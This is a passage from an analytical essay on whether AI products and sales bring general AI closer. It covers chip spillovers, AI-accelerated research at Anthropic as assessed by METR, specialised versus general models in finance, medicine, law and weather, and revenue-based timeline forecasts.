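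*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports that the experts surveyed were sceptical about the effect of massive funding, especially if it went to only a few approaches. Most preferred to combine several techniques. Companies have since spent enormous sums on one approach, large neural networks, and produced the broadest AI systems anyone has built. The experts' doubts were reasonable at the time, because nobody had yet shown that more computing power would predictably improve a language model.

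Computer games helped by creating a market for graphics chips, which do thousands of simple calculations at once. A game has to work out the colour of millions of pixels many times a second, and it can calculate most of them separately. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplications and additions that can also run in parallel, so the same chips suit it.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained an image classifier in five or six days on two Nvidia graphics cards made for gamers. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from their network's top five guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. This is probably the clearest case of a spillover, because the gamers who had paid for the chips' development weren't trying to advance AI.

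Products also supply data about what people want. OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in 2020, and customers' requests showed how often the model failed to follow instructions. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported using some of these requests to improve it. They hired workers to write good answers to a sample of the requests and to rank several of the model's own answers to others. They trained the model on the written answers, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used its predictions as a reward to train the first model further. People preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

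GPT-3 was already broad, however, so its customers asked about almost everything. Data from a narrow product usually helps only with that product's task. Google ran a free telephone directory service from 2007 to 2010, partly to collect recordings of people speaking. The recordings were useful for speech recognition, but they couldn't have taught a program much about anything else.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

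The fourth way could matter more than the others because its effects could compound. If AI products help researchers build better AI, the next products will help them even more.

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made these ratings. The company had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress by then. Both findings can be true, because handing over a quarter of the work speeds progress little if the other three-quarters causes most of the delay.

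The second finding soon went out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. They studied internal test scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many tests. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and thinks most of the acceleration comes from AI.

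The size of the speed-up depends on the models and methods used. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, lists two earlier estimates from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, lists the alternatives to METR's main estimate.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
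|---|---|
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku | about 1.7 times |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those using its most capable internal model said on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People may overestimate how much a tool helps them, but both numbers could also be right. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work 12 times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, and the tasks have to happen one after another. The whole process then speeds up by

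1 ÷ (1 − *f* + *f*/12)

If *f* is 0.45, the result is only 1.7. The remaining 55% of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, would then take more than 90% of the time.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets it when progress is, or the company expects it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI plausibly caused the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed a related early-warning threshold.

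On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't meet the threshold by itself, though it was unsure.

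Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR can't get access without the company's cooperation. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that this concerns critics. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing the details would help competitors go faster too. In the statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints, he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He also pointed out METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

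Another objection is that test scores exaggerate progress on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI, and finds that models complete much shorter tasks there than benchmark-based forecasts imply. He also finds that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could do 80% of the time grew far more slowly than those forecasts predicted. This is a good reason not to assume that AI becomes twice as useful when its test scores double. But Naam had little data from Anthropic, so he can't show that METR was wrong about the company it studied.

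Even if METR is right, this is only weak evidence that narrow products bring general AI nearer. The tool that speeds up Anthropic's research is a general-purpose model, and unreleased versions seem to have helped most. Google has used a much narrower system, AlphaChip, to arrange the components on several generations of its AI processors, although independent researchers have disputed how much better its layouts are. A tool like AlphaChip may save time on one step, but it can't choose which experiment to run next.

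Companies can also slow the loop down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommended 60 to 90 days. If a new model arrived every six weeks, a 14-day wait would prevent researchers from using the newest model for this work a third of the time, and a 60-day wait would prevent it entirely.

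### When products compete with research

Products need engineers, managers and computers that could otherwise go towards general AI. Chollet has complained, for example, that language models drew money away from other ideas. A similar worry applies to the two companies that tried hardest to turn theories of the neocortex into software.

Numenta started with Hawkins's theory but soon needed customers, so it developed Grok, which used its sequence-learning software to detect unusual behaviour in computer systems. It licensed Grok to another company in 2015. In 2023 it began selling software to run language models more efficiently on ordinary processors, although it had been founded to find an alternative to the conventional neural networks that those models use. Research on the Thousand Brains theory continued, but moved to a separate nonprofit in 2025.

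Vicarious began in 2010 as a research company with no product close to release. Its investors included Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos. By the time its CAPTCHA-reading network appeared in *Science*, the company was turning to robots for warehouses and factories. According to press reports, it had raised about $250 million, but Alphabet bought it for about $100 million. Some of its researchers, including George, joined DeepMind.

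Both companies moved from a general theory towards products with a clear buyer. This did not necessarily delay AGI. If their theories would never have led to general intelligence, no progress towards it was lost while their engineers worked on server monitoring and warehouse robots. Sales, or the prospect of them, also paid for research that might not have happened otherwise. Showing a delay would require evidence that the abandoned research was more promising than whatever the same people and money went to next. Researchers can also return to general AI after a business fails, as George did when he moved to DeepMind.

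Computing power may be a more serious source of conflict between products and research at today's AI companies. A chip can't train a new model while it is processing customers' questions. But companies can use customers' payments to buy more chips, so a product delays research only until its income pays for more computing than it uses.

### Do specialised products hold out against general models?

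If narrow products keep beating general ones in their own fields, companies will have less reason to build general systems. Goldfeder and colleagues expect this to happen. They compare AI to organisms and firms, which do best when they fit their surroundings closely, and predict that buyers will neglect models that are too expensive, unreliable or inaccurate for the job. They support this mainly with examples from biology and economics rather than comparisons of AI systems, though finance and medicine provide some of those comparisons.

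In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters. About half of its training text was financial, much of it from the company's own archives. The model did better on financial tasks than others of a similar size. Later that year, Xianzhi Li and colleagues compared its published results with those of GPT-4. GPT-4 correctly answered about 76% of questions that required calculations from company reports, while BloombergGPT answered about 43%. BloombergGPT was slightly better at picking out the names of people and companies. Bloomberg's data evidently couldn't make up for GPT-4's greater general ability, though GPT-4 had probably also used far more computing.

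In medicine, specialized models had a smaller lead, which they lost to a general model and then regained. In 2023 Google's Med-PaLM 2, a language model adapted to medicine, scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft then raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without training it further on medicine. They gave it similar solved questions as examples, asked it to reason step by step, and took a vote over several attempts with the answer options in different orders. In 2024 Google's next medical model, Med-Gemini, scored 91.1%.

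These comparisons don't separate the effects of specialisation from those of size, and the models also differed in other ways. Daniel Jeong and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by comparing general language models with versions of the same models that had extra training on medical text. They chose the best instructions for each model separately. In one set of tests, the medical version was better in 12% of cases, worse in 38%, and statistically tied in the rest.

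By 2025 general models were also beating finished products. Krithik Vishwanath and colleagues gave 1,000 questions to three general models and two AI services for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. All three general models outscored the medical services, and GPT-5 came first. But the questions came from public benchmarks, and the researchers didn't measure how well doctors worked with either kind of system. Doctors may also prefer a slightly weaker answer if it comes with a reliable reference.

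Specialised products can still be useful in law. The company Vals AI compared three legal research products with ChatGPT in October 2025, and all four scored between 74% and 78% overall. Lawyers working without AI scored 69%. The legal products were better than ChatGPT at citing authoritative sources, probably because they could search collections of legal material that ChatGPT couldn't, rather than because they had a more specialised kind of intelligence.

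The 2026 evidence is mixed. Belova and colleagues' small medical model beat larger general models, but the test questions suited it unusually well because they required chains of medical facts like those it had trained on.

Specialized models have kept a much firmer lead in weather forecasting. In December 2024, Ilan Price and colleagues at Google DeepMind described GenCast, a model trained on about 40 years of weather records. It was more accurate than the leading conventional forecast, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. It could produce a 15-day forecast in eight minutes on a single chip. A general-purpose model can explain such a forecast to a farmer, but would be poorly suited to calculating it.

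AlphaFold's lead in predicting protein structures has similar causes. It learned from a public database of roughly 170,000 structures that biologists had worked out over decades, and experiments can measure each prediction's error. In both fields the data consist of measurements rather than text, and the task stays the same from year to year. Goldfeder and colleagues are probably right about jobs like these. Their argument is weaker for jobs that depend on reading and writing, where knowledge of one subject often helps with another.

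In those jobs, many products that look specialised now contain a general model. Harvey sells AI to law firms and built its first products on OpenAI's models. In May 2025 it said it would also offer models from Anthropic and Google, because seven general models had outscored the original Harvey system on the company's own legal test. Anthropic's Claude Code is also a general model with tools and instructions for programming. The seller's work on instructions, data and checking can still be valuable, but rising sales of legal or coding assistants now mostly reflect demand for general models, not narrow ones.

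### What can sales reveal about timing?

Sales have one advantage over benchmarks, because customers pay for work they want done, not for answers to test questions. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, began using revenue as evidence in August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) try to predict when an "automated coder" will arrive, which they define as an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

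The method has three steps. The forecasters first compare the leading AI developer's annual revenue with the abilities of its models, measured by the ECI. They found that revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, so if a company earns *R* dollars when its best model scores *E*₀, it should earn

*R* × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15)

when its best model scores *E*. They then guess how much revenue an automated coder would bring in. Finally, they work out which score corresponds to that revenue, and estimate when models will reach it.

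Suppose a company earns $50 billion with a score of 161, and an automated coder would bring in $500 billion. The automated coder would score 176 under the formula, which is one year away at 15 points a year. But the forecasters expect revenue growth to slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold. At sixfold growth, revenue would take about 15 months to reach $500 billion, or 31 months to reach $5 trillion if that is the right threshold.

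The guess about revenue therefore matters a great deal, and there is no obvious way to make it. A comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) suggests asking whether AI coding will soon earn more than all software engineers combined. But competition may push prices down, and a program that replaced every engineer at a tenth of the cost would earn only a tenth of their pay.

Lifland and colleagues gave more weight to "uplift", which is how much faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made them twice as fast, that the speed it adds doubles every five months, and that an automated coder would make them 20 times as fast. The added speed would have to rise from 1 to 19 times their unaided speed, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in the spring of 2028. The revenue method and an older one, based on the length of tasks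 AI can complete, gave similar dates. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

AI companies' revenue can grow faster than their models' abilities. In April 2025 the same group published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. According to a discussion on Second Thoughts, when the group later checked its predictions, the revenue of leading AI companies was at 80% of the predicted level, while uplift was at only 17%. Revenue has since exceeded the prediction. Companies can increase revenue without making a better model by selling an existing ability to more customers, charging more for it or devoting more of their computers to serving customers.

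Adoption figures suggest that most of the recent growth has come from heavier use. US Census surveys, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok discussed in August 2026, show the share of firms using AI rising from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that rate the share would grow by about a third in a year, whereas Anthropic's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years. Existing customers must be spending much more or switching to Anthropic from its competitors. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%, so some customers are evidently still paying for benefits they expect but can't yet measure.

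Revenue can also lag behind ability. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers earns nothing directly, however capable it is. Anthropic has recently paused the general release of new frontier models, so while the pause lasts, its sales will be a poor measure of what its best systems can do. Large organisations also take time to change how they work, and some must wait for legal or security approval.

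AI Futures Project's forecasts changed sharply between August and November, and sales contributed little to the change. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the group's forecasts became only slightly earlier. METR then published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher", a more demanding milestone than an automated coder, to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They call METR's report the biggest single reason, and none of the methods in their summary uses revenue.

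They think METR's findings imply that AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Even their most aggressive August model had given that less than a 4% chance, and their earlier methods, including the one based on sales, had not led them to expect this. This isn't surprising, because most of the change happened inside one company, using models that nobody outside could buy.

High sales can't show that a product is general, either. Google's advertising business earned more than $200 billion in 2024 with systems that mainly predict which advertisements people will click on. A better sign of generality would be customers paying to use the same model for jobs its developers had not prepared it for, and continuing to pay after checking the results.
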